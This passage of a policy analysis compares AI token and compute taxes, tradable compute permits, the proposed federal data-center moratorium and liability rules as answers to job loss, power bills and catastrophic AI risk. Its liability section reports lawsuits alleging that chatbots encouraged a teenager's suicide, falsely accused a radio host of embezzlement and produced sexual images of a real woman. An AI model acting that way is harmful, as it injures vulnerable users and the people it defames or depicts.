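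That last exemption follows standard tax advice, since taxing inputs distorts production, but it fits badly with the worry about jobs. An insurer that replaces its claims clerks with a model is buying a business input, so it would pay no tax on the tokens, while a student using a chatbot for homework would. Irwin and colleagues also present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to even out the treatment of human and automated labor, but it can't do much of that because it excludes most automated labor inside firms.

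The tax would be hard to collect because the provider knows how many tokens it produced and the government does not. A company might report fewer tokens than it billed, swap in a cheaper model, or hide the reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that hosts the model audit the count in three steps. It would first try to verify the count from its own records and the model's visible output. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, as Norway has done in taxing oil. As a last resort, the developer would have to open the model's inner workings to an outside auditor. They concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so any tax introduced now would depend on the third. Companies will object to that step because it exposes trade secrets.

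The scheme is weakest when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, because the firm would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues simply apply the same duties to the combined company. They leave open what to do about businesses that run downloaded models on their own machines, though they suggest research into a registry of advanced chips and into hardware that can report its use.

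Irwin and colleagues answer five objections to their token tax. They argue that exemptions for small firms and a gradual start would limit how much the tax discouraged innovation or drove companies away. Some economists expect cheaper AI to spread so widely that everyone gains, as cheaper steam power once spread the use of coal, and fear that a tax would prevent this. Irwin and colleagues would therefore not charge the tax until AI had begun to transform growth. Because the United States has threatened tariffs over Europe's digital taxes, they propose that countries act as a group, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws. They accept that administration would be expensive but expect it to cost far less than the revenue that governments would otherwise lose. They answer supporters of a FLOP tax by arguing that the number of operations is a poor guide to economic value. If a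 developer halves the operations needed to write the code for a website, the FLOP tax on that job halves, but the token tax stays the same, as does the amount of human work displaced.

Several of these replies count against the tax as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. A tax that begins only after AI has transformed the economy would come too late to delay the transformation. Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a FLOP tax, which they see as an advantage of the token tax. Anyone who wants frontier development to slow down would favor the FLOP tax for the same reason. Irwin and colleagues do welcome combining the two taxes.

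Falling prices are a further problem for any fixed charge per token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes writer Dave Friedman's criticism of investor Mark Cuban's proposed per-token charge. Friedman says that providers could shrink their own token counts and that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to a price of $10 per million tokens, but if the price fell to 5 cents, the charge would be 20 times the price.

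Charging a percentage of the price, as both Casar's bill and Irwin and colleagues propose, is a simple remedy for the price problem. The problem may also be smaller than Friedman suggests. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later article from the same research, reports that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), an account of a talk on that work, reports that the average price weighted by actual use stayed fairly flat, presumably because customers moved to newer and more expensive models.

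A FLOP tax avoids the difficulty of defining a token and covers training and internal deployment, where much of the catastrophic risk arises. If a training run takes 10^26 operations and costs $200 million, a charge of 20 cents per 10^18 operations would add $20 million, or 10%. The developer could respond by training a smaller model, finding a method that needs fewer operations, or raising prices, and Faivre and Cen count all three as ways a corrective tax can work. They are right about more efficient methods when the goal is to reduce electricity demand, but such methods may increase catastrophic risk. A method that produces the same dangerous ability with half the operations makes that ability cheaper for everyone who learns the method, including people the tax never reaches. At a 10% rate the harm is probably small, because chips are scarce and developers already have a strong reason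 to use fewer operations.

A FLOP tax also encourages leakage, in which the taxed activity moves to places without the tax. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington, argues that an American tax would send investment abroad while hardly slowing AI worldwide. It names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies already look for sites, but doesn't estimate how much investment would move. Large data centers take years to build, and a 10% charge may matter less to a developer than reliable power and a supply of chips. Congress could also tax American companies' training runs anywhere in the world, though foreign rivals would still escape the tax. Leakage would leave less money for a worker fund. Its effect on catastrophic risk could be worse, because training might move to countries with weaker oversight.

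A country that imports AI can hardly slow its development. In Wossnig's simulation of such a country, modeled on Britain, compute and token taxes largely miss the profits that go to foreign owners, and a levy on revenue earned in the country or on license fees sent abroad does better. Irwin and colleagues, however, claim that a token tax captures value wherever customers are. The disagreement is partly about labels, since a percentage charge on tokens sold to local customers is close to the revenue levy that Wossnig favors.

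The token tax may also fail as a source of money in the long run. Growiec and colleagues model an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Software becomes abundant while chips and robots remain scarce, so income flows to the owners of the hardware and the share going to AI services falls toward zero. A token tax does well in the early years, when ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital, but its base then shrinks, while a compute tax keeps its base. The model is theoretical and makes many simplifications, but on its assumptions a compute tax, which also reaches training, is the better long-term source of revenue.

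### Selling a limited number of permits

Governments could also decide how much compute companies may build and let a market set the price. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, includes such a plan in its scenario *AI 2040*. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

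Growiec and colleagues quote the scheme from the scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In it, countries restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of robots and compute. Governments auction permits, companies trade them freely, and all citizens receive the revenue as a dividend. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, gives some of the scenario's numbers for 2032. The American cap allows 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000, and the dividend is $45,000 per citizen.

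Paying $45,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost some $15 trillion, around half of current national output. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, report that in the plan's scenario output grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. A dividend that large is a response to near-total job loss. Governments selling permits today would collect far less, and they would collect nothing if the cap were loose enough that nobody needed to bid.

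It is unclear whether the cap would be loose, because accounts of the limit differ. The review gives it as fourfold growth a year, while Rodriguez and Cox describe one doubling a year. Growiec and colleagues cite roughly fourfold growth for frontier compute now, so a cap at that level would restrain only the faster growth that the scenario expects once AI and robots can build more of themselves. A cap of one doubling a year would slow growth immediately. Compared with fivefold annual growth, it would add nearly seven months of delay for each year it lasted, or almost three years after five years. The delay would keep growing for as long as the cap held, unlike the delay from a constant tax.

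Growiec and colleagues judge that permits would work much like a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. They would spread the proceeds but leave ownership concentrated. Permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies must buy them before the hardware exists and the zones would be closely monitored.

The LessWrong reviewer supports the plan overall but thinks the robot cap would be its hardest part to negotiate. China and the United States have no obvious formula for dividing the total. The United States would object to dividing it by existing numbers of robots, and dividing it by population would be no easier to agree on. Governments would also have to define a robot. The reviewer worries that the cap would become a partisan issue, with Democrats wanting it tight to protect jobs and Republicans wanting it loose to create wealth. The reviewer also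 expects a severe shock to jobs in 2031, a year before the cap begins.

Chips in ordinary computers are another gap. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan would leave them alone for now, because too few exist for anyone to gather a dangerous number in secret. If output seemed likely to roughly double, governments might have to extend the permits to consumer chips or require designs that cannot train AI.

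*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable limits to encourage efficiency, so that universities and small companies can compete and energy use falls. The scheme would reward developers for getting more ability out of less compute, but that response weakens a cap meant to prevent catastrophe.

### Prices and quantities

If a government knew exactly how developers would respond to each price, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. Without that knowledge, a tax fixes the price but leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. Martin Weitzman's 1974 article "Prices vs. Quantities" works out which of these uncertainties does less harm.

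Let q be the amount of restraint, here the compute that companies don't build. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit of restraint, which is negative because the first restraint prevents the worst damage. C″ is the slope of its marginal cost, which is positive, and σ² measures the government's uncertainty about that cost. The advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

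With σ² at 4 and C″ at 1, a gentle benefit slope of −0.5 gives Δ = 1, so the tax is better. A steep slope of −3 gives Δ = −4, so the cap is better. The faster damage rises as restraint weakens, the more important it is for a government to get the amount of restraint right.

A tax suits electricity bills because they rise only gradually if data-center demand exceeds what was planned. A cap suits catastrophic risk if danger rises sharply beyond some amount of compute. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it lies, and a cap set above it would fail too. But the response to a tax is highly uncertain, with delays ranging from 79 to 314 days at a 100% rate, and the formula multiplies the advantage of the better instrument by that uncertainty.

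Robert Stavins argued in 1996 that a cap becomes more attractive relative to a tax when the benefit and the cost of restraint tend to be high at the same time. This matters especially for AI, because a breakthrough that makes compute far more profitable probably also makes it more dangerous. Under a tax, companies would respond to the breakthrough by paying the tax and building more. Under a cap, the permit price would jump but the amount of compute would not change. Someone concerned about both bills and catastrophe therefore has grounds for using a tax to address bills and a cap to address catastrophe, as Tinbergen's rule would suggest.

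### Would the government come to depend on AI?

A state that relies on AI for its income may be slow to restrain it. Irwin and colleagues point to countries that depend on oil revenue, some of which neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax their work. They use this comparison to argue for passing a token tax early, while governments still answer to workers. But the tax would also tie public income to AI sales. Norway shows that oil revenue does not always have this effect in a country with strong institutions.

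Something similar happened to American states with tobacco. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, with yearly payments that shrink when the companies ship fewer cigarettes. Some states borrowed against the money. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might miss its payments to the states, and attorneys general from more than 30 of them, who had earlier sued the industry, asked for a smaller bond to protect its ability to pay.

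Yet the same states kept raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in public places, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 24% in 1998 to about 11% in 2023. Higher taxes brought in more money, so the treasury and the health department mostly agreed. They disagreed over a court judgment that threatened to bankrupt the companies. If AI followed the same course, a government with AI revenue would probably accept higher rates and stricter conditions but resist anything that might close a developer down.

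Whether the government has a financial reason to slow AI depends on the policy. A public fund that owns half of each AI company, as Sanders proposes, gains when profits rise and loses when a safety rule delays a product. A token tax raises more as sales grow. Permits are different, because tightening the cap raises their price. With an elasticity of demand of 1, every tightening would raise total permit revenue, and even with an elasticity of 2, revenue would keep rising until the cap had removed three-quarters of the compute that companies would otherwise use. Officials who wanted more money would then have reason to tighten the cap. A complete halt would still end the income, and people who had come to rely on a citizen's dividend would have reason to oppose a halt. According to the LessWrong review, though, a dividend would make slower growth easier for the public to accept.

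For now, the sums are too small for the government to depend on them much. The $13.5 billion in the example is about a quarter of 1% of federal revenue. ITIF doubts that AI will ever erode the ordinary tax base, and calculates that labor's share of national income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined.

Governments also have a budgetary reason to favor AI even without a special tax on it. Gordon and Patel describe projections by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI lowers expected federal debt after three decades by 39 to 49 percentage points of national output, depending on the scenario. The improvement is largest where workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to owners of capital. Debt still rises in every scenario, to about 126% of output at best, so the government would still want the growth.

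The Food and Drug Administration pays for its tobacco regulation with fees from manufacturers, which Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent for AI. Congress fixed the total at $712 million a year from 2019 on, and the companies split it by market share, so the agency's income does not fall when smoking does. A similar fixed fee on frontier AI developers could pay for testing without giving the testers a financial stake in the industry's growth, but it would be far too small to support displaced workers and would not slow AI training.

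## Does halting data-center construction until safeguards pass serve both aims?

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data-center construction until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on their neighbors, whereas a tax on AI would let developers pay and keep building. They announced the plan in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors. News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that after the midterm elections, leading House Democrats called for a national halt. A halt would give immediate relief to people who object to a nearby data center, and it would give the industry a reason to want the laws passed.

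### The terms of the bill

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site can qualify as an AI data center by its use or its hardware. The use test covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The hardware test covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each. A large scientific supercomputer could meet the hardware test without running any AI. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not avoid coverage by dividing a campus into small buildings.

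From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site, even if the project was half finished. Data centers already operating could keep running, and the bill doesn't limit what they compute. Much would depend on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined. Its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones probably counts. If it didn't, compute could keep growing inside existing buildings. A 100-megawatt site whose new chips did twice as much work per watt would double its output without drawing more power.

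The halt has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet all the conditions below, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the halt.

| Condition for ending the halt | Popular grievance | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release | Harm to users | Covers released models, but not training or internal deployment |
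| Policies prevent job displacement by AI | Job loss | None directly |
| AI companies' wealth goes partly to the American people | Job loss, inequality | None directly |
| New data centers do not raise utility bills | Electricity prices | None directly |
| New data centers do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Pollution, water use | None directly |
| Affected communities can approve or reject new sites | Nearby data centers | May delay some sites |
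| New sites get no subsidies and create union jobs | Public spending, working conditions | None directly |

Taken literally, some of these conditions would be very hard to meet, since any gas-powered data center adds to climate change. In practice, Congress would judge whether it had met them, because the halt would end when a law ended it.

The approval condition is the bill's strongest link to safety. Federal reviewers would have to check that AI products do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". But a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The March announcement, Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), repeats the bill's phrase about humanity's future. The June summary, Ocasio-Cortez's office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of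 the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), weakens it to "long-term economic and social stability", although Ocasio-Cortez still refers there to "existential harm".

Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each site's electricity and water use, emissions, noise, wages, financing and subsidies. It could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The report would not have to cover which models a site trains. The bill sets no fines, and the only penalty it names is that the department could make future permits depend on compliance.

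A final section would bar exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI use to any country without laws comparable to those in the table. Almost no country would qualify at first. Even the European Union's AI law has no counterpart to the conditions on sharing wealth and on community consent.

### How a halt could become leverage

A company that dislikes safety rules currently benefits when Congress does nothing. Under a halt, inaction would block that company's expansion, so it would have a reason to lobby for whatever law let construction resume. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a possible bargain among the industry's opponents, in which neighbors would get a reprieve from construction and advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights would get leverage. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* argues from the left that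 a moratorium is "the only leverage we have" for winning democratic control of AI.

A later Congress could repeal the halt without passing any safeguards, whatever conditions the bill set. The halt's leverage would therefore depend on having enough votes to block repeal. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators could keep the halt in place, as could a president with 34 senators willing to sustain a veto.

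Those senators might want different things. Suppose 45 of them defend the halt, 30 mainly because of electricity bills and local control and 15 mainly because of catastrophic risk. If the industry offers to pay for its power lines and accept local vetoes, the 30 can accept and drop the halt, and the other 15 cannot block repeal. Companies would probably make that offer early, since connection costs and lost subsidies threaten a frontier developer less than a government veto over its products. Safety advocates would get their law only if they held enough votes themselves or if the others refused to settle without them.

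The wider campaign for a halt gives some reason to expect that a halt would be settled on local terms. In June 2026 more than 500 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium. In their letter, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*, they cite energy demand, pollution, water, electricity prices, lost jobs and economic concentration. They ask for rules to protect communities, families, the environment and health, which Congress could write without examining a frontier model.

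### What local and state halts have stopped

Towns and counties began stopping data centers before Congress considered doing so. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria by March 2026. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favored new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Over the whole year, voters favored limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided by November 4, according to a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia cited in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). Some restrictions passed by wide margins, with 79% of the vote in Sunbury, Ohio, and 87% in Perry, Ohio, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

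Most of these measures would do far less than the federal bill. Several apply only to sites above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State law often protects projects that already have approval. WVXU expects Ohio projects that are already permitted or under construction to go ahead largely as planned. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began within weeks, Fortune (2026) reports.

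Statewide halts are rarer. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed one that would have covered sites of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 (Common Dreams, *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*, 2026), but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. By early September, New York and Texas had full blocks on permits and at least 15 states had pending bills, according to Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). Heatmap, a news and research company that covers energy, rated New Hampshire the most likely to follow because its Republican governor had endorsed a halt.

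It is unclear how firm the two existing blocks are. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) describes New York's lawmakers as still considering a ban in November. According to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium, which suggests that a complete one is not already in force.

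Local opposition has stopped a growing number of projects. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024. The 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4% of the demand that analysts forecast for American data centers in 2035. The pace rose sharply in 2026. Heatmap's total for the first nine months surpassed $260 billion, about half of it from July to September, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Roughly half of the projects that met local opposition during the year were canceled.

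Another research firm, Relae, counted 16 canceled projects worth $64 billion in the same quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's figure for the quarter is about $130 billion, twice Relae's, and Heatmap thinks even that is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose a budget. Cancellations rose in both counts, but the value of the lost investment is uncertain.

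A canceled project may also reappear elsewhere. After a developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north in Stokes County, according to Understanding AI. Heatmap's published cancellation totals don't show how many of these projects moved. Baron Fung of the market-research firm Dell'Oro Group expects Ohio's restrictions to send developers to other sites, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). CNA also reports that the power capacity of American data centers under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026. That is good evidence that local opposition had not slowed the industry by the summer, though the figure predates the wave of cancellations from July to September.

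The concessions won by the backlash so far address local harms. National Law Review suggests that developers may fare better if they fund their own power infrastructure, generate electricity on site and put buffers around their buildings. Senate Republicans promoted a bill that would require state regulators to consider how to share grid costs, but not to adopt any standard. At least a dozen congressional Democrats have backed bans on data centers on federal public land. None of these steps would make a model safer. They are early responses to mostly local pressure, so a long national halt might produce something different, but there is no evidence yet that it would.

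### The effect on frontier training

Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and has spent much of the past two years correcting false claims about data centers, doubts that local opposition to them slows dangerous AI development. He estimates that frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no local block that has affected one. When a county refuses a data center, he says, others usually compete for it. He also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centers were built elsewhere.

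That estimate looks low for a large state. Suppose AI compute would otherwise quadruple in a year, and one state would host 2% of the new capacity. If none of that capacity moved elsewhere and training compute fell proportionally, compute would end the year 1.5% lower, a delay of about four days. A state that would have hosted 20% could cause a delay of about six weeks. But Masley's conclusion still holds if projects move easily, because the delay then shrinks toward zero.

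Developers could not avoid the federal bill by moving elsewhere in the United States. The bill would also have an effect much sooner than a local ban on new permits, because it would stop campuses due to open within months. A permit ban has no effect until the blocked buildings would have opened, which can be years later because large sites can wait that long for a grid connection alone.

Even so, developers could keep making bigger models for a while by taking compute away from their customers. The table shows how many months they could do this, assuming the largest training run normally quadruples in size each year and a developer's total compute stays fixed.

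| Share of compute in the largest run when the halt begins | Months until the halt limits training, using all compute | Months if half stays with customers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | 6 | 0 |

These shares are invented. The halt would affect a developer sooner if its next model depended on a particular unfinished campus. A developer might also choose not to divert compute to training. With capacity fixed and demand still rising, the price of AI services would go up, so every chip moved to training would cost more in lost sales. A developer that feared a rival's next model might still accept the loss.

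Once the halt began to limit training, it would slow development much more than the taxes proposed in Congress would. If better algorithms tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, and compute stopped growing instead of quadrupling annually, a year under the halt would bring about as much progress as five months without it. Each year that the halt limited training would add nearly seven months of delay. But chip factories could keep working, and unless they cut output for lack of buyers, stockpiled chips would allow a burst of construction when the halt ended.

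A halt would ease some complaints sooner than others. Scarcer and more expensive AI would slow the replacement of workers, including the insurer's claims clerks, though existing systems could go on replacing some of them. Electricity demand from data centers would stop growing but would not fall, and some customers could pay more at first. If a utility such as ComEd had already built lines for data centers that the halt left unfinished, regulators would have to decide who paid for them, and deposits might not cover the full cost. People living near a proposed site would gain the most certain benefit.

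### Building abroad

Local and state halts do not stop a developer from building in another country. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in July 2025, before the current wave of American restrictions. The export section of the Sanders bill is meant to address this. Under it, American suppliers could not ship chips to the Emirates for AI data centers, even to an American company, until the Emirates passed comparable laws.

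The clause would work better against American companies than against foreign rivals. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the Commerce Department would have to apply the ban to chips made abroad with American technology or designs, as it does under existing controls. The ban would slow foreign developers that depend on American hardware, but China also makes its own AI chips and could catch up during a long halt if they were good enough. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, dismissed the bill by saying "A moratorium is China First" (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth*, 2026). The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in favor of slowing down, but both made their support conditional on other countries doing the same.

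Masley also thinks export controls matter. He says a national halt with strict controls might be good policy, and that this is the main way his skepticism could prove wrong. Without them, he expects mainly drawbacks. Local restrictions make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most advanced models keep improving, so people see less of what those models can do. Size limits could also scatter computing into smaller buildings, making frontier training harder to find. The federal bill largely avoids that problem because its use test has no minimum size.

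### Would voters get the halt they need?

Masley thinks the polling shows that the backlash is about data centers themselves. He notes that when a Heatmap survey let people explain their opposition in their own words, very few gave a reason connected with catastrophic risk. Heatmap's analysis of press reports, cited by Understanding AI, found that water use was the most common reason for local opposition, though both Masley and Understanding AI think the public exaggerates the water problem. Masley fears that a politician who supports a halt will look tough on AI and face less demand for rules on models. The evidence supports his account of why people oppose data centers, but his fear rests on a guess about voters, who might equally want both a halt and rules on models.

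Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues against pausing AI on related grounds. He expects the popular version of a pause to be the easy one, in which the United States stops alone, without verified export controls or limits on internal deployment. Voters who dislike data centers do not need those provisions, and the controls would take a long time to set up. Leicht also thinks a pause could ruin today's developers financially without ending the pursuit of advanced AI. Others would then look for methods that need less compute, perhaps out of regulators' sight, and the current situation, in which democracies control the chip supply chain, might not return.

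Supporters of a pause reply that it is meant to give safety work more time, so they reject the comparison to a second roll of the dice. They expect national-security officials to resist a halt by the United States alone and to push the president toward an international agreement. They also point out that the Sanders bill already restricts exports. Leicht answers that officials might not intervene in time.

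The bill's text partly supports each side. It includes the export ban, which the House summary keeps, so a halt that draws on popular anger can still address foreign competition. But, as Leicht feared, the bill doesn't limit internal deployment. His prediction about how Congress would trim a halt and his opponents' prediction about national-security officials both remain untested.

People on the left disagree about the halt for other reasons. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls moratoria a "massive strategic blunder" that would probably concentrate wealth further, and argues instead for democratic oversight of AI development. Early signs from the property market support the worry about wealth. National Law Review reports that data centers with approvals and power are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build, and that their owners may be able to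 charge higher rents. A national halt would extend that advantage to every owner of a working data center. The bill's condition on sharing AI companies' wealth would not address the objection until Congress met that condition. Until then, owners who gained from the scarcity would have less reason than builders to want the halt to end.

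## Can one liability rule cover everyday harm and catastrophe?

A construction halt restricts every developer before anyone gets hurt. Liability law lets a company build what it likes but makes it pay the people it injures, so developers must decide for themselves which precautions are worth the cost. The same duty to pay could apply when a chatbot harms a teenager and when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) shuts down a hospital, which makes liability look well suited to both everyday harm and catastrophe. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, calls his version "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence and wanted to talk about accountability instead.

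### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her loss. Under the best-known test of reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $30,000 filter would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million injury from 10% to 5%. The filter prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the filter cost $60,000, the developer could leave it out and not be liable for the injury.

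Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so a demolition firm pays for its neighbors' broken windows even if it set its explosives cautiously. American courts apply this rule mainly to abnormally dangerous activities and to defective products. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Under negligence, a careful firm doesn't pay for harm that its precautions fail to prevent, so liability gives it no reason to do less of the activity. If an AI training run stays dangerous after every known precaution, then of the two rules, only strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to reconsider the run.

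Product liability draws on both rules. A plaintiff can claim that one item left the factory with a flaw, that the whole design was unsafe, or that the maker gave inadequate warnings. In most states, a plaintiff who challenges the design must also show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, so several bills would declare AI systems to be products.

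Injured people can sue, and so can the families of people who die. Someone whom a model endangered but didn't injure usually can't, because courts award damages for losses, not risks. A business that loses only money often can't recover it in negligence from a company it has no contract with. An insurance claims clerk replaced by AI has no case either, since replacing a worker with a cheaper method isn't a legal wrong, and a household with a higher electricity bill would have to complain to the utility's regulator. Of the main public complaints about AI, liability therefore addresses only injuries to users and other people.

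### Lawsuits over chatbots and images

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states on undisclosed terms. The settlement avoided a trial and an appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the judge's reasoning.

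Other cases have ended differently or are still pending. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and seven more suits against the company followed that November. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist who received the false claim hadn't believed it. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued only the developer, and Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists negligence and three kinds of strict product liability among her claims.

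Developers have less protection in such cases than social media companies had. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, report general agreement that the law doesn't cover generative AI, because the company's own model produces part of the content.

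Liability works fairly well for everyday harm. Each plaintiff knows what happened and which product was involved, and the developer usually has a record of the conversation. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is still hard, but a jury can hear evidence about it. A large company can also afford the damages. A developer that expected to lose 50 cases a year at $10 million each would face a $500 million bill, which it could reduce by changing the product. Some of those changes, such as more testing before release, might also catch dangerous abilities, but most would not. For example, training a chatbot to respond better to a suicidal teenager doesn't make it harder for a thief to copy the model's weights.

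### Why the incentive weakens for a catastrophe

A company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article and showed that companies facing it take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the victims could collect at most $500 billion, so the developer's expected payment is $0.5 billion a year, and its incentive to take care is a tenth of what it should be. In general, this fraction is the company's worth divided by the harm, so it shrinks as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

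A tenth is probably too high, because much of an AI company's value rests on investors' hopes for future profit and would disappear if the company collapsed. If victims could seize only $50 billion in cash, chips and buildings, the fraction would fall to a hundredth.

Negligence can give a developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, so it would be worth buying at any lower price. Under strict liability, it would cut the developer's expected payment from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion, so the developer would spend no more than $0.25 billion on it. Under negligence, if courts regarded the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would free the developer from liability altogether, so the developer would spend up to $0.5 billion. Shavell reached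 the same general conclusion about defendants who can't pay in full. The developer would not buy a safeguard costing between $0.5 billion and $2.5 billion under either rule.

Negligence works this way only if a court can tell what reasonable care was. Judges learned this for cars and drugs from thousands of accidents, but frontier developers are still inventing their safety practices. Executives also have reasons besides lawsuits to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, but those reasons exist under any liability rule and evidently leave room for disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

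Proof would be difficult too. If a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime, not the model, caused the deaths. The developer's case would be stronger if the terrorist had downloaded the model and removed its safeguards. After a disaster on that scale, many of the people entitled to sue would be dead, and the courts might not be working.

### Proposed repairs

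Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when their AI systems cause smaller accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should add punitive damages when a system causes harm that its developer can pay for but could easily have caused harm too large for the developer to pay for. Courts normally have to find malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but under his proposal they would not.

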